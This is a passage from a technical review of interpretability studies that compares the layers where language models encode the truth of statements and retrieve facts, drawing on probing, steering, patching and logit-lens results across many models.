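| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

The random direction had almost no effect on truthfulness or on anything else. Its KL divergence was less than a tenth of that for the difference in means, so the control does not show how an equally disruptive random shift would affect the answers.

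The directions also improved multiple-choice accuracy on other question sets without retuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA (trivia), and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU (exam-style questions). The directions therefore probably capture more than the wording of TruthfulQA's answers.

ITI is weaker evidence about depth. Li and colleagues chose the heads with the most accurate probes, which were mostly in the first two thirds of the model. Shifting only these heads worked better than shifting every head, which raised the score only to 35.4. They did not try shifting the same number of heads in the late layers, so the results do not show that the middle layers are the best place to steer.

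### A truth direction for simple statements

Truth is hard to separate from popularity in TruthfulQA, because its false answers are also the popular ones. Marks and Tegmark instead used templates to write thousands of short statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". Other sets contained comparisons of two numbers, city and translation statements negated with "not", or pairs of city statements joined with "and" or "or".

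The negated statements help separate truth from probability. Truth correlates strongly with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text among the plain city statements ($r = 0.85$), but the correlation is $-0.63$ among the negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. A direction that only tracked probable text would therefore misclassify many of the negated statements.

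The patching experiment with Chicago and Toronto led Marks and Tegmark to focus on the vectors over the end of the statement and its full stop. They looked for a truth direction in the deepest of these, which in LLaMA-2-13B is the vector over the full stop at layer 15 of 40. Patching the full stop at later layers had little effect, presumably because the relevant information had already moved to later positions.

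The smaller LLaMA-2-7B showed the same pattern. In the 70B model, the group over the full stop appeared for city statements but not for translations, so the location can depend on the text even within one family of models. The choice of layer mattered less. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed separate clusters, and the plots looked similar for any layer from the early middle to the late middle.

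The plots showed no such separation in the earliest layers. It emerged quickly in the early middle layers, and somewhat later for the more complicated statements joined by "and" or "or". For negated city statements, the direction from false to true was at first the opposite of the one for plain statements. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and eventually they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents something like close association, which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not", and only later represents truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar change, with a general truth direction replacing one tied to negation by the middle layers.

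The probes also worked across topics. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The two sets have almost no vocabulary or sentence structure in common, so it is hard to see what superficial feature they could share.

### Turning false into true

For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark used the same prompt format as in the Chicago experiment, but with Spanish translations. They added a truth direction to the vectors over the end of the final statement when that statement was false, and subtracted it when the statement was true. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by that direction's probe.

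They measured the result as a normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, with a superscript for true ($+$) or false ($-$) statements and an asterisk for runs with the intervention. For false statements pushed towards true,

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_{*} - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

For true statements pushed towards false, the plus and minus signs in the superscripts swap. An NIE of 0 means that the intervention had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. Suppose the average difference is 0.7 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, a gap of 1.5. If the intervention raises the figure for false statements to 0.475, an increase of 1.275, the NIE is 1.275/1.5 = 0.85.

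The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-13B. In each cell, the first number is for false statements pushed towards true, and the second is for true statements pushed towards false.

| Direction learned from | Difference in means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 |
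| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 |

The second row is the best evidence for the middle-layer view. A direction learned from statements about cities, applied no later than layer 15, nearly reversed the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary. In the 70B model, a direction learned from the same statements gave 0.81 and 0.95. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) rates this two-way intervention as more specific evidence of causal use than a probe's accuracy.

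Difference in means did far better than logistic regression, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. Part of the advantage may simply be the size of the push. The difference-in-means vector covers the whole distance between the average false and the average true activation. The logistic-regression vector only has to cover that distance as measured along its own direction, so its length is

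$$\lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two directions. If they are 60 degrees apart, it is half as long.

The last row of the table does not fit the view well. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write ordinary text and ended each passage with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. They did not label anything in these passages true or false, yet the difference in means between the two kinds of passage steered the verdicts with NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54, better than the direction learned from both kinds of number comparison.

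They suggest that this is because true translations are also much more probable text ($r = 0.95$), so a push towards "probable" may have much the same effect as a push towards "true". Probes trained on the likely and unlikely passages did worse than chance on some of the statement sets where truth and probability diverge, so the direction is a poor guide to truth in general. But the interventions used only the plain translations. Repeating them on negated statements would help show whether the model's verdict depends on truth or probability. The comparison also omits one of the survey's recommended controls, a random vector of the same length, which would show how much of the effect any push of that size could produce.

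### Layer sweeps in newer models

LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2 are old models, and the studies that used them concentrated on a few sites. Researchers have since run layer sweeps on newer models, training the same kind of classifier separately at every layer and comparing the results. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being what guessing would give.

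Two sweeps from 2026 used different data and probes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) trained linear probes at the last token on ready-made pairs of correct and incorrect answers, much as Li and colleagues had done. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had each model write its own answers, asked GPT-4o to grade them, and trained a small neural network to predict the grade from one layer's activations.

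| Sweep | Model | Best layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 64% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | about 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | about 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | about 28 of 35 | 80% |

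In Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC on a set of short factual questions rose unevenly to 0.877 around layer 20 and then declined gradually. In all six cases, the best layer comes before the last one, but only four of the best layers are middle layers as defined here. Gemma's peak is at the edge of the late layers, and its curve fluctuates so much that the exact position of the peak may mean little.

The peaks also tend to be broad. Lee and colleagues found that the most informative layers form a continuous band. On TruthfulQA, for example, layers 17 to 21 of Qwen2.5-7B all scored above 0.93. Across their three models and three datasets, the exact middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer in each case. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, predicted truthfulness before the model began its answer and did better when they averaged probes over many layers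 than when they used only a few. The information is therefore spread over much of the network and peaks gently somewhere past the first third.

Lee and colleagues also report that removing the difference-in-means direction from the activations lowered the AUROC of a linear probe from 0.928 to 0.499. The probe would fail in this way for any two classes, so the drop does not show that the models keep truth in a single direction. Removing the direction makes the class means equal, and a theorem that Marks and Tegmark quote implies that no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess.

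Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, combined a layer-by-layer probe sweep with steering in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to argue for or against a statement and sorted the replies by whether they argued for the true side. Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers of all four models. They then steered each model with a difference-in-means direction and recorded how often it switched sides. With the best settings, three models switched in nearly every case. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, switched in 11 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

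Steering worked best at layers 12 to 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12 to 15 of 40 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 12 to 16 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 18 or 19 of 36 in SmolLM3-3B, all between 30 and 53 per cent of the model's depth. This comparison of steering at different depths fills part of the gap that Li and colleagues left. It is slightly uneven, because a shift in a late layer has fewer layers left in which to take effect.

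Researchers have chosen very different layers for Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model with 80 layers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) lists ten probes for truth or lying, which use layers between 18 and 36. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses layer 33 because probes there transferred best between five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts, fiction and ethics. But *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, uses layers 48, 56, 64 and 68.

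Some of this spread probably comes from differences between the tasks, since deciding whether a given statement is true differs from deciding whether the model has made something up. How researchers choose layers also contributes. For two of the ten probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5, where the probes scored close to or below chance on most tests. The study moved them to layers 22 and 36.

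At least one result conflicts with the case for the middle layers. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that deeper layers separate hallucinated from sound answers more strongly. In that study, the model answered from a supplied passage, and layers were ranked by the weights a combined detector learned, not by a separate probe at each layer.

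The token position can matter as much as the layer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the last generated token with the last token of the first sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which often kept generating text after answering, using the first-sentence token raised the average AUROC from 0.73 to 0.88. In a Mistral model that usually stopped after one sentence, the average rose only from 0.85 to 0.87.

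Bhatnagar and colleagues also tried a detector that used only the question tokens, before the model had written anything. On the trivia questions, it predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.940 when the detector could also use the answer. The activations therefore contain information about correctness before the answer begins. But a model could represent that a question is obscure, which would predict errors well, without representing its answer.

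### Why the signal weakens in the late layers

Most explanations of the decline start from the fact that the last layers produce the next token. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose that a model drops internal signs of confidence in its last few layers because it does not need those signs to produce the next token. They did not test this explanation, and their sweep shows that detection gets worse but not why. *PARALLAX* also describes the final layers as dominated by next-token prediction.

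Wang and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why intermediate layers work better: these layers hold richer information about meaning, their features happen to suit the task, they compress away redundant information, or they have a high effective capacity for information. For each hypothesis, they computed one or more quantities at every layer, picked the layer that scored best on each, and checked how well a detector worked there. To test compression, for instance, they measured how sharply the path from one token's vector to the next bends, and picked the layer with the straightest path. None of the quantities consistently led them to good layers.

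The intrinsic dimension of the activations is roughly the number of independent features needed to describe them. It often peaked twice, first in the intermediate layers and then near the output, where the peak was usually higher. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, and that the second appears when information about particular words returns as the model prepares its next token.

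Choosing the first substantial peak instead of the highest one raised average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73 in the Llama model and from 0.81 to 0.85 in the Mistral model. The layer chosen this way was also the best or close to the best for other tasks that depend on meaning, such as sorting news stories by topic or spotting sentences with a word swapped at random.

These results support the first half of the hypothesis, that intermediate layers are good places to read meaning in general. The second half has less evidence. Wang and colleagues did not test whether removing the returning word-level information would restore detection. On these question sets, picking the layer where a trained detector had the lowest validation loss also worked almost as well as their criterion, without any assumption about dimension.

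The information can also still be present when a detector's score falls. Late layers may add so much other material to the stream that a classifier trained on a few thousand examples can no longer pick out the same signal. At the last token of a finished answer, the model is about to predict what follows, such as a full stop or a new line. If the late layers at that position are mainly processing punctuation, a weaker truth signal is to be expected there, and it is little evidence about the same layers when the model is about to write "Olympia".

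## The case that the two findings describe different steps

On a third view, the late-layer and middle-layer findings are both right because they concern different steps at different token positions. A truth probe classifies an answer already in the text as true or false, while the logit lens, as Chuang and colleagues used it, tracks the model's prediction of a word it has yet to write.

In the full version of this view, a model collects facts about a subject at the subject's own tokens, mostly in the early and middle layers. It then moves the relevant fact to the position where it must predict the answer and turns that fact into a high score for one token. Checking a finished statement is a separate computation at later positions. It can be complete by the middle layers because the model only has to compare the given answer with stored information, not find the answer itself.

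### One sentence, position by position

The sentence "The capital of Washington State is Olympia." can be treated as having one token per word. Both the model's prediction and what researchers have measured differ from position to position.

| Position | What the model predicts next | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| "State" | "is" | Which facts about the subject the vector holds |
| "is" | "Olympia" | How the answer's probability rises (lenses, DoLa) |
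| "Olympia" | the full stop | Whether the answer is true (Li and colleagues) |
| the full stop | the next sentence | Whether the statement is true (Marks and Tegmark) |

Attention in any layer can use only the outputs of lower layers, at the current position or earlier ones. In a 32-layer model, the layer-14 vector at "Olympia" can therefore depend on what layers 1 to 13 computed at "is", but not directly on what layers 14 to 32 computed there. Those upper layers can affect the vector only by influencing which word the model writes next. In the probing experiments, the researchers supplied that word, so the upper layers at "is" had no effect on the vector.

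A probe can succeed at layer 14 at the word "Olympia" even if "Olympia" ranks far from the top of the next-token predictions at layer 14 at the word "is". Recognizing that two names belong together is easier than picking one name out of tens of thousands of tokens. But if the probe really tracks truth, something in the first 14 layers must connect Washington State with Olympia, which contradicts a strong late-layer view in which only the upper layers store that fact.

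*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* separates research on the truth of input statements from research on the correctness of a model's own output, and shows how early probes can read the truth of an input. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes misclassified almost all negated statements. This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that a model represents association before truth.

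### The stages of factual recall

The view draws on research on recall to explain what happens before the answer appears. Popovič and Färber (2026) summarize the standard picture in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. In this picture, attention fetches the answer from the subject's last token, as Meng and colleagues hypothesized, and also carries information about the relation (such as "capital of") to later positions.

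Much of this picture comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly completed with "Apple".

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" measures what a model recalls about a subject by applying the logit lens to the subject's last token and calculating the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia passages about that subject. The share grew through the layers to nearly half. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, for example, the vector at the last token of "Iron Man" yielded "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling the early MLPs' additions at this position cut the share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling the attention heads' additions cut it by less than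 30 per cent. When the relation comes after the subject, as in the Beats Music prompt, the model adds this information at the subject's position without access to the words that specify which fact is needed.

Geva and colleagues then blocked attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. Blocking the relation's words lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent in the middle and upper layers. The largest drop came at an earlier layer for the relation than for the subject, so the last position receives the relation before the subject. The order was the same in prompts that mention the relation first.

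Attention often carries the answer itself from the subject to the last position. In 68.2 per cent of queries, the top token of the attention heads' update to the last position was the model's eventual answer in at least one layer. The same was true of the MLPs' updates in 31.3 per cent. When attention supplied the answer, the answer's average rank at the subject's position was about 1,000, so attention was selecting it from many other facts and not just copying the most prominent one.

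Geva and colleagues found that 30.2 per cent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL involve a head whose own weights link the subject's name to the answer. Most such heads are in layers 24 to 45. This partly supports the late-layer view, because upper heads that store facts add information of their own as well as passing on the output of earlier layers.

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that no single component produces the answer at the last position in Pythia-2.8B. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", regardless of the relation in the prompt. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain". Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs raise the scores of countries in general. The correct answer scores highest because every contribution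 raises its score. Subject heads can also raise wrong answers, as when one raises the score of "basketball" for a prompt about which country Michael Jordan comes from.

Addition of this kind can produce sharpening by itself. Suppose that the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Olympia" and "Seattle", and the relation heads add 2 to "Olympia" and "Sacramento", the capital of California. With only the subject heads' contribution, "Olympia" and "Seattle" would each have 47 per cent of the three tokens' probability. With both, the logits are 4, 2 and 2, and "Olympia" has

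$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 2e^2} \approx 79\%$$

The rise from 47 to 79 per cent comes from heads that favour state capitals in general and contain nothing about Washington.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) reports that the lookup happens late. When the 12-layer GPT-2 small was prompted for a country's capital, the country's name first appeared at the last position at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two attention heads had moved the country's name to that position, and a deep MLP then pushed the vector towards the capital, although one of the heads could already do part of the conversion. If that is how a model finds a capital, Chuang and colleagues' phrase about higher layers injecting factual knowledge is literally accurate.

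Lv and colleagues also found that the final layer lowered the correct token's score and favoured frequent tokens in every model they studied, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Late layers can therefore weaken an answer as well as sharpen it. They interpret this effect as a safeguard against overconfidence, because training heavily penalises confident wrong answers.

### Differences between model families

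GPT-2 and Pythia are old models, and later work shows that the stages vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Like Meng and colleagues, they added noise to the subject and restored one component at a time. Early MLPs at the subject's last token mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers stood out in Qwen models and in the DeepSeek models built on Qwen.

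The contrast between the models is less clear than this suggests. When Choe and colleagues severed the most influential layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the effect of restoration fell by 84 per cent for MLPs but only 8 per cent for attention. They think information flowed around the severed attention layers. Blocking attention outputs completely over five layers did cause a large drop. Even so, the MLPs clearly matter in Qwen too. LLaMA-3.2-3B was an exception in its family, because early attention mattered more than early MLPs in the blocking test. The models differ mainly in which component enriches the subject, and in most of them this happens early.

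The timing at the last position varies more. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the last position's vector from one prompt to another in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. If a vector from a prompt about the language of France makes a prompt about the capital of France produce "French", the relation controls the output at that layer. If a vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan makes it produce "Tokyo", the subject controls the output. Agarwal counted each as taking effect at the first tested layer where copying succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, provided it also did so at the next tested layer.

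In all four models, the relation took effect earlier than the subject, by 31 to 44 per cent of the model's depth. The subject's effect began at layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3-8B but not until layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. The prompts also covered past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols, so this order seems to be a general feature of how the models fill in a requested item.

Agarwal also swapped the vector at the subject's own position. In the early layers, this changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, while swapping at the last position almost never did. In the late layers, the pattern reversed. Agarwal describes the delay as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge", but the experiment supports only the claim about routing. Replacing France's vector with Japan's at an early layer is much like changing the word in the prompt, so it would change the answer even if the model had not yet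 looked up anything about Japan.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence that the answer itself is present at the subject. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the vector over the subject's last token to the unembedding direction of the answer's first token. On known facts from T-REx, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, the maps ranked the right token first 53 to 55 per cent of the time in three models. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 14 to 18 per cent of the time.

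The maps worked best at about 75 per cent of depth, or around layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Agarwal found that control of the answer passes from the subject's position to the last position at layers 20 to 22. The answer may therefore be easiest to read at the subject's position after that position has largely stopped affecting the output.

Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a subject's vector is roughly a sum of its attributes, and that a small network selects the attribute that matches the relation. They confirmed this with interventions only in one-layer models trained on made-up facts. When those models had too few dimensions to store every fact cleanly, 78 to 84 per cent of their wrong answers were other attributes of the right subject.

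### Guess, then refine

Gupta and colleagues propose that models first guess common words and then refine the guess, which may explain what the last position predicts in the layers before the answer arrives. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to find the top token at each layer of four models.

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 per cent of top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of final predictions. The model later replaced about 80 per cent of the first-layer predictions that were frequent tokens, and nearly all of those that were rarer tokens. Gupta and colleagues reason that early layers have gathered little context, so a common word is the best guess.

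A tuned lens might favour common words because it saw them often in training. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a version with a thousand times fewer updates from the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the lens's predictions at early layers. This makes a training artefact less likely, but it does not show that later layers use the early guess. "Guess" may also be too strong a word for the lens's output when an early layer contains little other information to decode.

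The depth at which a fact appears depends on the length of the answer. One-token answers first became the top prediction in the middle layers, at about layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. The first token of longer answers emerged later, at around layer 25. Within three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

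All three tokens belong to the same fact, but "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. Depth therefore seems to reflect how hard the next token is to predict, not whether it is factual. Gupta and colleagues analysed only answers that the models got right, so these figures don't show the depth at which errors form.

In multiple-choice tasks, the valid options became the top-ranked predictions in the first half of the model, and the later layers chose among them. To check this without a lens, Gupta and colleagues copied vectors from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into a question with options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when the vectors were copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were copied at a later one. As in Agarwal's experiments, the model determines what kind of answer to give before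 it selects a specific answer.

A similar late choice appears when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. In all four model families, the logit lens clearly separated the memorized answer from the prompt's answer only in the second half of the network.

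### How a truth signal could sharpen the next fact

So far, judging one statement and producing another have been separate steps. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) links them in a small artificial model. The idea is that false statements tend to occur together, so a model can predict text better if it tracks whether the text has been accurate so far. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance.

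Each training example for the artificial model had four tokens, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Both attributes (here, the capitals) were correct in a share $\rho$ of examples and random in the rest. After "France Paris Japan", the model should give "Tokyo" a high probability, but after "France Cairo Japan" it should spread its probability over many answers.

The model has one attention layer followed by normalization. Write $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of subject $x$, $e$ for the direction that represents a token as input, and $u$ for the direction that raises its output score. After training, the attention layer turns the first pair, $x$ and $y$, into

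$$r(x,y) = \big(a\,e_{s(y)} - a'\,e_x\big) + \big(b\,u_{g(x)} - b'\,u_y\big)$$

where the coefficients $a$, $a'$, $b$ and $b'$ are positive and $s(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ really belongs.

For "France Paris", the formula subtracts France and adds it back, since Paris belongs to France. It also raises and lowers the score of "Paris". These terms cancel completely if the coefficients are equal and partly otherwise. For "France Cairo", nothing cancels, because the formula subtracts France, adds Egypt, raises the score of "Paris" and lowers the score of "Cairo". The squared length of the resulting vector is greater than that of the true pair's vector by $2aa' + 2bb'$.

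Normalization then divides the whole vector by its length. "Japan" adds the same push towards "Tokyo" in both cases, but that push ends up larger after the true pair because the rest of the vector is shorter. After the false pair, the leftover push towards "Paris" also takes probability away from "Tokyo". With every coefficient set to 1 and the position terms left out, the normalized score of "Tokyo" is 0.45 after the true pair and 0.33 after the false one, where "Paris" also scores 0.33. With 20 possible answers and the scaling factor the model would use at that size, "Tokyo" gets about 76 per cent of the probability after the true pair and 35 per cent after the false one.

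Normalization also makes truth linearly readable. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for this solution, a linear classifier can separate true from false pairs at the attribute's position with normalization but not without it. In this model, the difference in length produces both the truth direction and the sharper prediction.

The two abilities also develop at different times. A one-layer model with learned embeddings memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500, around when the model began to lower its confidence after false pairs. Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences went through the same phases.

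Llama-3-8B also behaves as the hypothesis predicts. When completing a sentence about which language someone speaks, it gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Linear classifiers separated true from false sentences with more than 95 per cent accuracy in all middle and later layers, and were most accurate at layer 11. Adding three times the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences at that layer tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences.

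This shows that a middle-layer truth direction can affect the next fact in a real model, but not that normalization is the reason, and Ravfogel and colleagues present the artificial model as a proof of concept. Their result suggests one way steering along a truth direction could work. The added vector might make the model treat the text so far as reliable, and so raise its confidence in facts it retrieves in the usual way.

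### The reported depths compared

The table groups the reported depths by position. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so a difference of one layer means little.

| Measurement | Model | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the subject's last token** | | | |
| Restoring the vector helps the answer (Meng and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Answer easiest to read (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) | Llama-3.1-8B | about 24 of 32 | 75% |
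| **Where the model predicts the answer** | | | |
| Relation, then subject, takes effect (Agarwal) | Llama-3.2-3B | 6, then 18 of 28 | 21%, 64% |
| Same | Llama-3-8B | 10, then 20 of 32 | 31%, 63% |
| Same | Phi-2 | 14, then 24 of 32 | 44%, 75% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-3B | 16, then 32 of 36 | 44%, 89% |
| Most heads that store facts (Geva and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL | 24–45 of 48 | 50–94% |
| Capital overtakes country (Lv and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 10 of 12 | 83% |
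| One-token answer reaches the top (Gupta and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Same | Llama-3-8B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| First token of a longer answer reaches the top (Gupta and colleagues) | both | about 25 of 32 | 78% |
| **In a finished answer or statement** | | | |
| Plain statements separate, negated ones do not (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 of 32 | 13% |
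| Truth easiest to read (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2025) | Llama-3-8B | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Deepest strong patching effect over the full stop (Marks and Tegmark) | LLaMA-2-13B | 15 of 40 | 38% |
| Most accurate attention head (Li and colleagues) | LLaMA-7B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Best probe (Lee and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Best probe (Bhatnagar and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | about 20 of 28 | 71% |
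| Same | Gemma-3-4B | about 28 of 34 | 82% |

The layers described as "middle" and "late" overlap considerably. Relative to model depth, the best probe in Qwen2.5-7B is at a later layer than the one where Llama-3-8B starts to favour a specific answer. *DePass* (2025) reports that truth probes at the final token of Llama and Qwen models generally improve with depth, often passing 90 per cent accuracy in the middle-to-late layers.

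The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models allow a closer comparison, because several studies used them and they all have 32 layers. In these models, the truth of a finished statement is easiest to read at layers 11 to 14. A specific answer arrives at layer 20 according to both patching and the tuned lens, which are quite different methods. So there is a gap between judging a statement and producing an answer, but it lies mostly within the middle layers. The layer at which the relation takes effect is less certain, because it moves from 4 to 14 as Agarwal's threshold rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The corresponding layer for the subject stays between 18 and 20.

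### What the view predicts

If late layers added factual knowledge, every token of a factual answer should emerge late. On the staged view, a token should emerge late only where the model still has to retrieve and select something. Pythia's three-token answers fit the staged view better, because their last tokens emerge before the middle of the model.

The view also predicts that changing the subject's vector will alter the answer only up to a certain depth, and that changes at the last position will start to alter it at about the same depth. Agarwal found this crossover in all four models. The two rival views are compatible with it but don't predict it.

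A stricter test would try to impair recall and the judging of finished statements separately. If these are different steps, blocking the last position's access to the subject in the upper layers should stop a model from producing "Olympia" but leave it able to judge the finished sentence. The test should use the model's own verdict of true or false, because a probe at layer 14 cannot detect changes in later layers. Deleting the truth direction at every position should harm these verdicts far more than recall. If middle-layer truth representations guide all factual output, both abilities should suffer.

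The artificial model also implies that a false sentence should weaken the sharpening of the next fact. Llama-3-8B's lower confidence after false sentences is consistent with this, but Ravfogel and colleagues measured only the final probability. Applying a lens at every layer could show whether the right answer appears as usual and its probability then rises less, or whether the model retrieves it more weakly from the start.

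## Does late appearance in the vocabulary mean the answer was undecided?

Gupta and colleagues traced only answers that the models got right. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, traced the correct answer to every TruthfulQA question, whether or not the model would have given it, and reached a more extreme conclusion. In four of five model families, most correct answers did not enter the logit lens's top ten before the final layer. Gao calls this "late crystallization" and argues that factual knowledge stays implicit in the residual stream until the final layer abruptly turns it into a prediction.

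A correct answer can rank low because the model has not yet selected an answer, because it never assigns the correct one a high probability, or because it has already selected the correct one in a form that the unembedding does not decode. A low rank alone is therefore not strong evidence for the late-layer view.

### What MechLens measured

Gao measured the emergence depth of each correct answer's first token, with $k = 10$. If the token doesn't enter the top ten at any intermediate layer, its emergence depth defaults to the final layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, 702 of the 817 answers (85.9 per cent) had an emergence depth equal to the final layer. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the mean emergence depth for answers whose first token entered the top ten before the final layer.

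| Model | Layers | Share at final layer | Mean, all answers | Mean, the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | 30.8 | about 14 (43% of depth) |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% | 27.4 | about 22 (79%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% | 27.3 | about 23 (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% | 46.0 | about 39 (81%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% | 29.4 | about 23 (72%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% | 26.3 | about 24 (76%) |

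Gao reports a range of 26.8 to 93.4 per cent across the five families, using a slightly lower figure for Mistral from a smaller sample. On 1,200 MMLU questions, the share in Qwen2.5-7B was 98.2 per cent.

### Late or never

Because of the default value, an answer that reaches the top only at the final layer gets the same score as one that never comes near the top. In Gao's results for Qwen2.5-7B, the share at the final layer was 64.7 per cent for $k = 100$, 85.9 per cent for $k = 10$ and 100 per cent for $k = 1$. The last figure can't mean that all 817 tokens reached first place at the final layer, because the model would then have begun every answer correctly, and it ranked the best true answer above the false ones on only 22 per cent of the questions. An unknown part of the 85.9 per cent therefore consists of answers that never reached the top ten at any layer.

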